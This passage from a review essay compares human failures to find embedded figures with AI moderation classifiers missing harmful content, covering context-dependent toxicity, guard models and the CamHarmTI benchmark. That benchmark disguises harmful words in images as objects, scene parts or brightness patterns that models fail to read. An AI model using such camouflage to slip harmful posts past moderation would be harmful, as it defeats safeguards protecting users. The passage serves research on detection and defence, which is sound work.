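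The researchers then tested whether classifiers performed better when given the parent comment. They collected labels for 10,000 comments without context and 10,000 others with it, and compared several classifiers on comments labelled in context. Adding the parent's text raised AUC from 79.3% to 81.9% for Perspective and from 78.1% to 81.7% for another classifier, trained on 100,000 news comments. Neither gain was statistically significant, and classifiers built to process the parent separately showed no consistent improvement.

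Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that comments whose label depends on context were too rare for classifiers to learn from, or for any improvement to show. The test's size supports the second explanation. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, so each test set contained about 30 toxic ones, and a real gain of three points could easily have gone undetected. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), concludes that the benefit of context may be visible only in sets with enough context-sensitive comments.

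Later results are mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that some studies gained 2 to 6 points of F1 by adding article titles, usernames or earlier comments, while others found that generic context made no difference or lowered performance. *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gains from adding features of the parent tweet. Its labels came from the Perspective classifier, with people checking the annotations, so the gains partly measure how well one classifier predicts another's labels.

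Most systems still classify comments in isolation, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

### Language models shown the parent comment

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested language models on a much larger set of about 1.25 million comments on news articles. Crowd workers had labelled each comment without seeing its parent. The main model, Claude Haiku 5.5, answered the same question as the crowd workers.

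Haiku wrongly flagged 12.1% of the non-toxic comments that contained no form of "you" and 50.9% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker, judged against the others, wrongly flagged 5.9% and 10.0%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but passed the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Haiku uses the word as a shortcut cue for toxicity, and the word is more common deeper in a conversation, where people address each other. By Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while by the crowd workers' labels it fell slightly.

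Adding the parent increased Haiku's error among replies from 1.29 points per level to 1.59, even though the parent shows that "you" is the person the writer is answering. The original crowd workers had not seen the parent, so this comparison could be unfair to Haiku. But other people labelled 9,903 of the replies after seeing the parent, and their labels showed no rise either.

Replacing "you" with third-person words removed 67% of Haiku's error when the model received comments alone. When it also received the parent comment, replacing "you" in both comments removed only 25% of the error among replies where either comment addressed someone. Something else in the exchange must therefore have contributed to the error, but the experiment does not identify it.

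People and models also differed in how they used the parent. Yue and Vance calculated how many times as likely a reply was to be labelled toxic if its parent was toxic. When the parent was visible, this ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 for people but fell for all seven language models. People may have recognised replies that joined in an attack, although different people labelled the replies with and without the parent.

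These people labelled only 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original crowd workers. On Wikipedia, context had made toxic labels more common, so the overall effect of context seems to depend on the conversations or on the people labelling them.

### Surroundings as evidence and as a guide to meaning

Classifiers can therefore miss harmful content when they ignore the surroundings, but also when they use them. When She et al. showed guard models harmless Wikipedia passages along with a chatbot's reply, 8.4% of the verdicts on replies changed. They checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong. They suggest that guards may associate informative text with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input is complicated. In VLSU, by contrast, models were more likely to judge a harmless pair "unsafe" when one part of it was unsafe.

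Such errors are likely when a classifier receives a post and its context as a single text. *ModelCitizens* (2025) gave Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service the context, the statement and the reply in this form. The score applies to the whole text, so a threat in the context can raise it even if the reply objects to the threat.

A possible solution is to use surroundings only to interpret the content, and never as evidence of harm in themselves. The difference between these two uses is clearest when the same two replies follow two different posts.

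| Preceding post | Reply "Agreed" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's attack him tonight" | Harmful | Harmless |
| "Let's call off the attack" | Harmless | Harmful |

Suppose a classifier gives each post a score p and each reply a score r, and flags the reply when p + r exceeds a threshold t. To get all four cases right, it needs

p₁ + r₁ > t,  p₂ + r₂ > t,  p₁ + r₂ ≤ t  and  p₂ + r₁ ≤ t.

The first two conditions imply that p₁ + p₂ + r₁ + r₂ is greater than 2t, and the last two imply that it is at most 2t, so no choice of scores can satisfy all four. The classifier whose two cues are a threatening phrase and a forum layout has the same limitation, because multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms. To get these cases right, a classifier has to score the reply differently depending on the post before it.

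Interpreting a post in context should also carry over better to new places. "Agreed" accepts a proposal on any forum, whereas the share of harmful posts with a particular layout can change. But surroundings can also be evidence of harm. If most replies to a post are abusive, that is a reason to suspect an ambiguous reply. A classifier that ignored this evidence would lose some accuracy on familiar traffic, as image networks trained on random backgrounds did on ordinary photographs.

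### A guard trained on controlled combinations

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this approach. Its guard model, JudiAct, first writes three short notes: what the input establishes, what condition affects the help requested, and how the safety rules apply. It then checks the notes against the original image and request and chooses one of four actions: allow, warn, ask for verification or refuse.

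The test includes quartets, in which two images each appear with the same two requests. In one quartet, the images show parts of a lifting sling, one visibly frayed and the other not. One request is about lifting a load, and the other is about using the sling in a lesson without a load. The annotators marked a combined risk only when the frayed part appeared with the lifting request. The request changes the combined risk for one image but not for the other, which the researchers call an interaction.

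JudiAct's training used such groups of related cases. For the sling, it compared the correct placement of the single "risk" label with the three wrong ones. A general tendency to answer "risk" raises the likelihood of all four placements equally, so the model improves only by telling the cases apart. In signal detection terms, this part of the training rewards higher sensitivity but not a shift in the criterion. It raised F1 on combined risk only slightly, from 49.2 to 50.5.

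The table shows in how many quartets each model got all four cases right. JudiAct started from Qwen3-VL-4B, and neither Qwen model had the special training. Some counts are calculated from the totals He and colleagues report.

| Judgment | Quartets | JudiAct | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined risk | 60 with an interaction | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined risk | 60 without | 20 | 1 | 1 |
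| Action | 60 with an interaction | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Action | 60 without | 29 | 9 | 12 |

JudiAct was much better than the untrained models at identifying combined risk, though it still failed on about two-thirds of the quartets. It chose better actions than they did only where the effect of the request did not depend on the image.

The researchers also report that JudiAct recovered the correct interaction in 60% of quartets, against 0.8% and 2.5% for the Qwen models. However, a guard that always output "no combined risk" would score 50%, because it would be right about the 60 quartets without an interaction. The Qwen models scored far below that, which suggests that they performed poorly at the labelling task itself and that part of JudiAct's gain came from learning the task.

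A classifier could answer the sling quartet correctly without interpreting the combination. It could give one point for visible damage and one for lifting, and report a risk at two points. Only a crossed pattern, like the one with "Agreed" and "No", rules out this kind of scoring, and the main results do not separate crossed quartets from the others.

JudiAct also did better than other guards on MSSBench, a collection that places the same request in safe and unsafe scenes. When it screened requests before a chatbot answered, average accuracy over the two kinds of scene was 64.7%, compared with 57.3% without a guard and 62.1% with the next best one. This is some evidence that JudiAct uses surroundings to judge a request, but it is far from reliable. The tests also don't show whether it would keep this ability when long harmless text surrounds the same requests.

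## How people miss familiar figures in a background

People also overlook things they know well when the surroundings change. Psychologists have studied this since the 1920s. One possible cause is a failure of figure-ground segregation, the perceptual step that separates an object from its background. In a well-known drawing by the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin, a white vase and two black faces in profile share the same edges. When a viewer sees the vase, the edges give it its shape and the black areas seem to continue behind it as a shapeless background, but the white area becomes the background when the viewer sees the faces. *Threshold Differences on Figure and Ground* explains that researchers now describe this in terms of which side the edge belongs to, since that side looks shaped and in front.

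The Gestalt psychologists argued that people perceive organised wholes from the start. Wertheimer (1923) opens *Laws of Organization in Perceptual Forms* with the sentence "I stand at the window and see a house, trees, sky." Nobody sees the hundreds of separate brightnesses and shades that the view contains in theory. Wertheimer proposed rules by which vision groups these pieces. Things that are close together or similar tend to form a unit, as do lines that run smoothly into one another (the rule of good continuation). *Prägnanz in visual perception* (Van Geert and Wagemans, 2023) states the school's general law that the organisation will be as "good" as the conditions allow.

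According to *Task set and instructions influence the weight of figural priors*, the Gestalt psychologists also held that vision first decides which regions are figures and only then compares those regions with memory. If so, vision never compares a familiar shape with memory when the shape's lines have joined up with the surroundings, and knowing the shape well should not help anyone see it.

### Gottschaldt's hidden figures

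In 1926, Kurt Gottschaldt, a student at the Psychological Institute in Berlin, published an experiment on whether people notice familiar figures inside more complex drawings. *Revisiting Gottschaldt* (Behrens, 2000) describes the experiment. Gottschaldt showed people five simple geometric figures for one second each and asked them to memorise the figures well enough to draw them. One group saw the figures three times and another group 520 times. Both groups then saw more complex drawings for two seconds each, without knowing that each drawing contained one of the figures. In both groups, fewer than 10% suspected that a figure was there. Even when Gottschaldt told them to search, only about 30% could find it.

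The second group had seen the figures more than 170 times as often as the first, so repetition alone evidently had little effect. But the drawings were so difficult that hardly anyone noticed the figures, and a small benefit of familiarity may not have shown up.

Gottschaldt used easier drawings in the second part of the study, *Über den Einfluß der Erfahrung auf die Wahrnehmung von Figuren*, published in 1929. Twenty times, people compared the sizes of two figures shown one after the other. Both were always the same figure, so people saw it 40 times. Gottschaldt then added a line to the figure, slipped this new drawing between two showings of the original, and asked people to describe it.

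Everyone was warned that "disturbing pictures" would come up, but at different times. Seven people heard the warning before the 40 exposures, and in 12 of 14 cases they immediately saw the new drawing as the familiar figure with a line added. Eight people heard it just before the new drawing, and they didn't immediately see the familiar figure in any of 16 cases. They saw a funnel, a shovel or a fan instead, although in eight cases they found the familiar figure afterwards.

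Gottschaldt concluded that expectation made the difference. By the end of a long series, the first group had stopped thinking about the warning and expected the same figure again, while the second group was ready for something else. The groups were tiny, but the contrast is too large to be chance, and it recurred with other drawings after some people from the second group had moved to the early warning. The exposures still mattered, because without them nobody would have expected that figure. Expectation also had limits, since none of four people saw the figure when it was more firmly built into the drawing, even with the early warning.

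### What makes a figure hard to find

In *Individual Differences in Ease of Perception of Embedded Figures* (1950), the American psychologist Herman Witkin turned Gottschaldt's puzzles into a test of individual people. He wanted to know how strongly the surroundings influence what a person sees. In another of his tasks, people judged whether a rod inside a tilted frame was upright. Those who could ignore the frame were better at finding hidden figures.

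The Embedded Figures Test asks people to find a simple shape in a complex drawing and trace its outline. *Global and local perceptual style, field-independence, and central coherence* describes the group version, which has 18 scored drawings in two five-minute parts. The score is hard to interpret because researchers have taken it as a measure of perceptual style, intelligence and executive function (the control of one's own attention and actions), as Huygelier, Van der Hallen and colleagues (2018) note in *The Leuven Embedded Figures Test (L-EFT)*. A low score therefore doesn't prove that someone has trouble separating figures from backgrounds.

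Witkin's drawings also mix several ways of hiding a shape, including shading, parallel lines and patterns that look three-dimensional. De-Wit, Huygelier and colleagues (2017) made a more controlled set for *Developing the Leuven Embedded Figures Test (L-EFT)*. They drew 16 target shapes with three to eight lines each, varying whether the shapes were symmetrical and whether they were closed. Each shape appeared in four larger drawings of the same size, which differed in how many of the shape's lines continued into the surroundings, from none to all. On each trial, people saw the target above three drawings and chose the one that contained it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

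In the first experiment, 255 students had no time limit and chose correctly on 86% of trials. In the second, another 188 students had three seconds, and 82% of their answers were correct. Continued lines had by far the clearest effect. When their number rose by one standard deviation, the odds of finding the target fell by a factor of about 5.5 in the first experiment and 9.4 in the second.

Accuracy falls less than those factors may suggest, because people can also guess. For an open, asymmetrical shape with an average number of lines, the fitted model implies that accuracy would fall from about 89% to 66% in the first experiment and from about 85% to 52% in the second.

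Symmetrical targets were somewhat easier to find, as the researchers had predicted, but closed shapes had no consistent advantage. Targets with more lines were easier to find, not harder, perhaps because they gave people more to look for. The proportion of a target's lines that continued into the background mattered most, so a shape that kept some of its line endings was easier to find.

De-Wit and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism. Some nerve cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to a short edge but stop responding when the edge becomes part of a longer line. A shape whose lines all continue beyond it would then lose part of the signal that marks where its sides end. The experiments did not measure brain activity, and the researchers present this as one of many possible explanations.

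### Evidence that familiarity helps

An early study challenged Gottschaldt's conclusion. According to Hock, Gordon and Marcus (1974), in *Individual differences in the detection of embedded figures*, Djang found in 1937 that earlier experience with simple dot patterns did help people identify them inside larger patterns. Zuckerman and Rock later objected that Djang had asked people to mark the units they divided the pattern into, which would have encouraged them to take it apart.

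Hock and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity using letters, which people have known for years. In their first experiment, 32 students saw a capital letter next to a design and pressed a button if the design contained the same letter. Turning everything upside down made the letters less familiar without changing their lines. The students took 1,134 milliseconds to find upright hidden letters and 1,289 to find inverted ones, and the share they missed rose from 4.3% to 8.6%. With plain letters that were not hidden, inversion added only 23 milliseconds, so familiarity helped mainly with finding the letter in the design.

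A second experiment used a lowercase letter as the target and hid the capital, so that people could not compare two identical shapes. Inversion then slowed people by 108 milliseconds with hidden letters and 58 with plain ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the first result may therefore have come from people matching shapes directly.

A different kind of display provides stronger evidence against the Gestalt view that people separate figure from background before they recognize objects. In *Must Figure-Ground Organization Precede Object Recognition?* (1994), Peterson and Gibson showed people a black area and a white area that shared an edge. On one side, the edge traced part of a familiar object, such as a table lamp. People more often reported seeing that side as the figure first when the object was upright than when it was upside down. Turning the shape upside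 down doesn't change its area, symmetry or curvature, so these features cannot explain the difference.

In *Does exposure within an experiment affect the influence of familiar parts versus wholes…*, Flowers and Peterson (2026) used the same method with 96 students. Each display lasted 90 milliseconds, and a scrambled pattern followed it. They made four versions of 38 shapes, two of them by cutting the object's outline into parts and rearranging them.

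| Shape on one side of the edge | Share of trials on which people saw that side as the figure |
|---|---|
| Familiar object, upright | 82.6% |
| Familiar object, upside down | 75.9% |
| Rearranged parts, upright | 61.9% |
| Rearranged parts, upside down | 60.7% |

The cleanest comparison is between the first two rows, where the effect of familiarity is about seven points. The 21-point gap between intact and rearranged objects is harder to interpret, since rearranging the parts may also make an outline less figure-like in other ways. The researchers also replaced 13 people whose results for upright objects were far from the average. If most of those results were low, the 82.6% is somewhat too high.

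Evidence from brain damage also suggests that memory of whole objects influences which side of an edge becomes the figure, rather than coming into play only afterwards. Flowers and Peterson describe earlier work on people with damage to the perirhinal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. These people saw intact familiar objects as figures no more often than rearranged ones.

These results conflict with Gottschaldt's less directly than they may seem to. Peterson's participants knew lamps from years of experience, while Gottschaldt's had seen a meaningless figure many times in one study. The lamp's edge was also complete, so the visual system only had to assign it to one side, whereas the lines of Gottschaldt's figure belonged to larger shapes. Familiarity may be enough to decide which side an edge belongs to when both are about equally likely, but not enough to separate a figure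 from lines it is strongly grouped with.

Seeing the solution can have a much larger effect than seeing the figure by itself. Researchers make Mooney images by turning photographs into black and white with no greys. *MooneyMaker*, a 2026 paper on software for producing them, explains that they are hard to recognise because the viewer cannot tell whether an edge belongs to an object or only to a shadow. According to *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, people typically fail to recognise such an image even after several viewings. Once they have seen the original photograph, they recognise the image without effort, and the effect lasts for days, months or even a lifetime.

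A single look at the photograph helps viewers find the object in the picture, whereas 520 exposures to a simple figure did not help Gottschaldt's participants find it in a drawing. The photograph shows which edges in that particular picture belong to the object, while Gottschaldt's participants learned the figure alone and never practised picking it out of a drawing. The lasting benefit applies to the picture whose solution viewers have seen, and not necessarily to others.

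*Effects of practice and transfer in the detection of embedded figures* (2004) reports that people got better at finding hidden figures with practice. The improvement carried over to new items only when the figures and their basic elements were of the same kind as before, or when the same search strategy worked.

### Objects in unsuitable scenes

People can overlook an object even when it stands out from its background. *Satisfaction of Search Can Be Ameliorated by Perceptual Learning* distinguishes the search for a camouflaged object from ordinary visual search, such as looking for a Q among Os, where the letters stand out clearly from the page but are hard to tell apart. People can also miss an object because it doesn't belong in its surroundings, even when it is easy to separate from them.

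Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz tested how well people detect out-of-place objects in *Scene Perception* (1982). They named an object, flashed a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, and then marked a place in it. People had to say whether the named object had been there. In some drawings the object floated in the air, was the wrong size, or was unlikely to occur in that setting, such as a sofa in a street. People detected these objects less well than ones that fit the scene, and the researchers concluded that a scene's meaning affects perception of its objects very early.

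In *Does Consistent Scene Context Facilitate Object Perception?* (1998), Hollingworth and Henderson argued that the result came from response bias. People who have just glimpsed a street will more readily say "yes" to a car than to a sofa, whether or not they saw either. To measure sensitivity fairly, researchers have to compare how often people say "yes" to "sofa" when a sofa is there and when it is not. The earlier study instead averaged the false alarms ("yes" answers when the object was absent) for names that suited the scene and names that didn't.

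An invented example shows how this could create an effect from nothing.

| Named object | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | d′ from its own false alarms | d′ from averaged false alarms (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the scene | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Does not suit it | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.78 |

Observers in the example are equally good at detecting both kinds of object, but averaging the false alarms makes them seem much better at detecting the suitable ones.

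Hollingworth and Henderson first repeated the original experiment and got the same result. When they corrected the measure, the advantage for suitable objects disappeared. They also removed the bias by asking people to choose between two objects that suited the scene equally well or equally badly. After seeing a farmyard, for instance, people might choose between a pig and a chicken, or between a mixer and a coffee maker. They were no better at choosing between suitable objects than between unsuitable ones.

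Davenport and Potter (2004), in *Scene Consistency in Object and Background Perception*, found that people named objects in briefly shown photographs more accurately when the objects suited the background. But some of the correct names may have been guesses, since someone who glimpses a four-legged shape in a farmyard can guess "cow" and often be right. Surroundings clearly affect the answers people give, but the evidence that they affect how well people see the object is weaker.

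### Rare targets and unattended ones

People also miss a target more often when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare, often in less time than they usually needed to find one, even though the tools were no harder to see.

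*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) later showed that the criterion shifted while sensitivity stayed about the same. The shift is partly reasonable. Suppose an observer wants to make as few total errors as possible and has a d′ of 3, which reproduces the 7% miss rate when targets are common. Under the usual bell-curve model, this observer should miss 22% of targets when one picture in ten has a target and 51% when one in a hundred does. People shifted their criterion less than that. But at an airport, a missed weapon matters far more than an unnecessary bag search, so minimizing total errors is the wrong aim.

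Several attempts to make people less cautious failed. The method that worked was to interrupt the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned after each picture whether they were right. They kept a better criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

People may miss some rare targets because they press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and rarity then made little difference to how often they missed targets. Their pictures were simpler than the luggage images, though. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in a harder, luggage-like search, people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

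People can miss even something large and distinct if they are looking for something else. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location. All 24 could see the gorilla when the researchers showed them the image again afterwards, so they were able to separate it from the background.

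Expertise may have helped a little, since four radiologists noticed the gorilla and none of the 25 people without medical training did. But with so few sightings, the difference could be due to chance. The radiologists were far better at their assigned task, finding 55% of the nodules compared with 12% for the untrained group.

People sometimes fail to report things they have seen. In the experiments by Nartker and colleagues, observers who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still guess the unexpected object's colour, shape or position better than chance. The radiologists were not asked to make such guesses, so some may have registered more of the gorilla than they reported.

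| Cause of the miss | Example | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The figure merges with its surroundings | A shape whose lines continue into a larger drawing | Ending the lines at the shape's edge, or showing the viewer the solution |
| The object seems unlikely in the scene, so people hesitate to report it | A sofa in a street | A choice between two equally likely or equally unlikely objects |
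| Targets are rare, so people say "no" too readily | A tool in one picture in a hundred | Short periods with common targets and feedback |
| Attention is on something else | A gorilla in a lung scan | Directing attention to the object |

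## People and models on the same hidden figures, and the limits of the comparison

Researchers have to show people and models the same pictures to find out whether both miss the same things. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with harmful posts in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*. Their benchmark, CamHarmTI, tests models that accept both images and text.

### A harmful word formed by a scene

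CamHarmTI contains more than 4,500 posts in five categories, including hate speech, threats and encouragement of self-harm. Each post has a harmless caption and a picture that includes a sentence with one word missing. The picture forms the missing word, and the post is harmful only with that word in place. In some pictures, objects such as seashells spell the word. In others, parts of an ordinary scene look like letters, such as when the people and picnic things at a family beach outing form the word "die". In the rest, only differences in brightness show the word.

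As a control, the researchers presented the same sentences as black text on white. They also had each model judge the sentences as text, and kept only posts where the model called the complete sentence harmful and the incomplete one harmless. A model that missed one of these posts had therefore already recognised the same sentence as harmful.

The table gives the share of missing words that five of the 12 models read, along with the results of four people who knew that each picture contained a word.

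| Reader | Plain text | Word made of objects | Word composed from a scene | Word in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 100.0% | 90.6% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 84.4% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4 | 97.7% | 88.7% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100.0% | 73.7% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| LLaVA1.5-7B | 76.3% | 54.1% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Four people | – | 97.0% | 95.75% | 98.25% |

Eight of the 12 models read at least 96% of the words shown as plain text, but none read more than 2.1% of the words composed from parts of a scene. The paper's abstract attributes the 2.1% to ChatGPT-4o, but the results table lists it for LLaVA1.5-7B and gives 0.3% for ChatGPT-4o.

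Whether a model flagged a post mostly depended on whether it could read the words. Grok 4 flagged 92.7% of the posts in plain text and 6.3% of those with composed words. But LLaVA1.5-13B flagged 38.9% of the posts with composed words while reading only 0.4% of the words, so nearly all of those flags had some other cause. Every post in the test was harmful, so the results can't provide a false alarm rate to check whether this model simply flags posts more readily.

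Li and colleagues asked 114 people who did not know about the hidden words whether posts were harmful. The participants were right in 64–89% of cases, depending on the kind of picture and whether they used a phone or a computer. But they saw only six posts, all harmful, so anyone who called every post harmful would have had a perfect score. The percentages also don't fit the reported groups of 97 phone users and 17 computer users judging two posts of each kind, so the difference between phones and computers is unreliable. Still, the participants had less help than the models, which were told that the picture contained text and that the text might be harmful.

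The researchers chose pictures partly because text-recognition software read a smaller copy better than the original, and then checked by hand that people could read the words. This selection favours people over models, so the benchmark shows that such misses occur, but not how common they are among real posts.

### Remedies in CamHarmTI

Further training helped most. Li and colleagues trained two models on 500 examples of each kind of picture, changing only the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 89.3% of the composed words, up from 0.5%, and flagged 87.6% of the posts, up from 30.9%. LLaVA1.5-7B read 68.1% of the words, up from 2.1%. Both models did about as well as before on a general test of image understanding. Training only the early layers of Qwen's vision encoder worked almost as well as training all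 of it.

Shrinking the picture also helped with both composed words and words in brightness. The idea came from how people see pictures, since a shrunken picture loses fine detail much as a distant one does.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt did not help. Qwen2.5-VL-72B read 0.56% of composed words without the examples and 0.57% with them, while the share of posts it flagged fell from 11.3% to 2.6%. For the other two models, the reported scores on every kind of picture are identical to two decimal places with and without examples. This looks more like a table error than a result, so the evidence comes from one model.

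### Newer models and real moderation images

Models from 2026 have the same weakness. For *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. The images contain web addresses, contact details and slogans that people can read by squinting or stepping back. The researchers scored transcriptions by how closely they matched the correct text, with 100 for a perfect match. Six people scored 98.6.

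| Model | Original image | Reduced to an eighth of its width and height | Reduced to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

Shrinking the images helped the Gemini and Qwen models but not Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Nearly all the images mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, so a model's score also depends on how well it reads Chinese. The researchers were collecting cases that a deployed model had failed on, so low scores are to be expected, though not necessarily from other companies' models.

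Shrinking the images helped every model tested to read hidden English text. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which one text appears in sharp outlines and another in soft shading at the same place. Ten people read 96.3% of the shaded texts completely. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read at most 1%, even when told to ignore the outlines and read the shading. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read 94–100% of the shaded texts.

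Shrinking the picture is therefore a useful second check, but a few successful tests can make it look more reliable than it is. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models recognised at most 5.4% of hidden words and objects at full size and 91–100% at reduced sizes. When Peng and colleagues ran other models on the same benchmark at two fixed sizes, none exceeded 34% without special training. The best size may vary from picture to picture, and a moderation system has no advance information about which one to use.

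### Where the letters get lost

Peng and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen3.5-9B. They trained probes on its vision encoder, using artificial images that differed only in whether they contained hidden text. The probes detected the presence of text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96–0.98. They were much worse at telling ten possible characters apart, with an AUC of at most 0.72 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for Latin letters. So the encoder captured the presence of text but only weak information about what it said.

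A probe identified the characters better when it used only the parts of the image containing them. At one layer, its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.65 when the researchers moved the same selection elsewhere in the image, keeping its shape and size.

They also tested whether fine detail or the number of image pieces caused the failures. The model divides an image into pieces and converts each into a token, so the other tokens might dilute a hidden word as a long text dilutes a harmful passage. The table gives reading scores on the real moderation images.

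| Version of the image | About 400 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail kept | 26.4 | 29.2 |
| Fine detail filtered out | 39.3 | 67.0 |

Cutting the number of tokens raised the score by only 2.8 points, while filtering out detail raised it by 12.9 points with the longer input and 37.8 with the shorter one. The table doesn't fully separate the effects of token count and detail, because the filter was stronger in the shorter version and reducing the token count also removes some detail. But fine detail evidently matters more than token count. Changing only the contrast helped much less than filtering.

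A new training method brought Qwen3.5-9B to 88.6 on the original images. A second copy of the model received the reduced image and the correct answer, and the first copy learned to match the second copy's predictions from the full-size image alone. Ordinary training on correct answers brought the model to only 72.5 and lowered its score on questions about documents from 95.9 to 64.7. With the new method, the document score fell only to 93.0.

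The gain came largely from the vision encoder, as in CamHarmTI. Training the encoder alone brought the score to 71.1, compared with 29.3 for training the language part alone. A better language model alone would therefore probably not solve the problem.

### Dots, lines and fragments

The gap between people and models varies greatly with the kind of picture, and hidden words are an extreme case. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 12 kinds of picture in which the viewer has to assemble a whole from its parts. Seven people answered a sample of the questions, giving 35 human answers for each kind of picture.

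| What the viewer had to recognise | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Word in a scene | 82.9% | 8.4% |
| Animal in a scene | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Figure in coloured dots | 65.7% | 46.6% |
| Animal drawn with typed characters | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Animal in sparse black-and-white patches | 71.4% | 88.2% |

The last row reverses the usual result. Pu and colleagues suggest that these pictures keep an animal's overall shape but remove its texture, which may make the shape easier for a model to use. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 recognised 44.6% of the animals drawn with typed characters, and GPT-5.5 recognised 0.9%.

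The paper's main text says in one place that the models' instructions contained no task-specific hints, but an appendix lists prompts that explain how each kind of picture works. Hints do not seem to explain the gap between people and models, because on the same 60 questions, three models got 18–30% right and two of the people got 66.7%.

*ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) studied figures in coloured dots more closely, using pictures like those in tests for colour blindness. Ten people recognised 89.7% of the hidden figures, while GPT-4o recognised 19.0%. On plain black-and-white silhouettes, GPT-4o got 77.4% right. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell further, from 86.7% on silhouettes to 1.7% on dots.

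Zhang and colleagues then trained models on pairs of a silhouette and its camouflaged version, so that the vision encoder learned to represent both similarly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recognition of hidden figures rose from 0.1% to 47.7%. Without the part of the training that linked each pair, recognition reached only 21.6%.

The closest match to Gottschaldt's drawings comes from a set of psychological tests published in 1976. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapted 20 of these tests for models, and a 2026 revision covers 39 models. In the Hidden Patterns test, test-takers decide whether one given shape occurs in a line drawing. The Hidden Figures test is harder because there are several possible shapes and the drawings are more complex.

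| Participant | Hidden Figures | Hidden Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| University students | about 65% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 70.0% |

The students' score on Hidden Figures is derived from their average over all 20 tests. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the students on Hidden Patterns and much worse on Hidden Figures. Memorised answers do not explain GPT-5.5's success on Hidden Patterns, since it got 98.8% on newly generated items. On new Hidden Figures items of the usual difficulty, it again got 25%.

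### The analogy as an argument

The comparison with human perception can be stated as five premises:

1. The observer recognises the figure when it appears alone.
2. The surroundings cause the miss.
3. The observer misses the figure by failing to separate it from its surroundings.
4. People and machines miss the same things.
5. The same remedies work for both.

If all five premises were true, research on people would be a good guide to when classifiers fail and how to fix them. The table shows how well the premises hold for hidden words and for three other causes of misses.

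| Premise | Hidden words | Dilution in long texts | Learned wording | Shifted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the figure alone | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Surroundings cause the miss | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Fails to separate the figure | Partly | No | No | No |
| Same misses | No | No direct comparison | No direct comparison | No direct comparison |
| Same remedies | Partly | No | No | Partly |

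Models read hidden words easily in plain text, and guard models caught about three-quarters of harmful passages in short texts. But the probes that Wang and colleagues studied relied so heavily on phrasing that they may never have learned to recognise the harm itself. If so, their failures on new wording are unlike a person's failure to find a familiar figure that has been hidden.

The third premise fits hidden words only in part. Information about where the letters are helps a probe identify them, as expected if the model had trouble separating them from the scene. But removing fine detail also helps, which suggests that the detail masks the letters. Gottschaldt's figures are hidden instead because their lines continue into the larger drawing, and blurring the drawing would not reveal them. GPT-5.5 can find simple shapes among continuing lines, so the failure on hidden words is not a general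 inability to find embedded figures.

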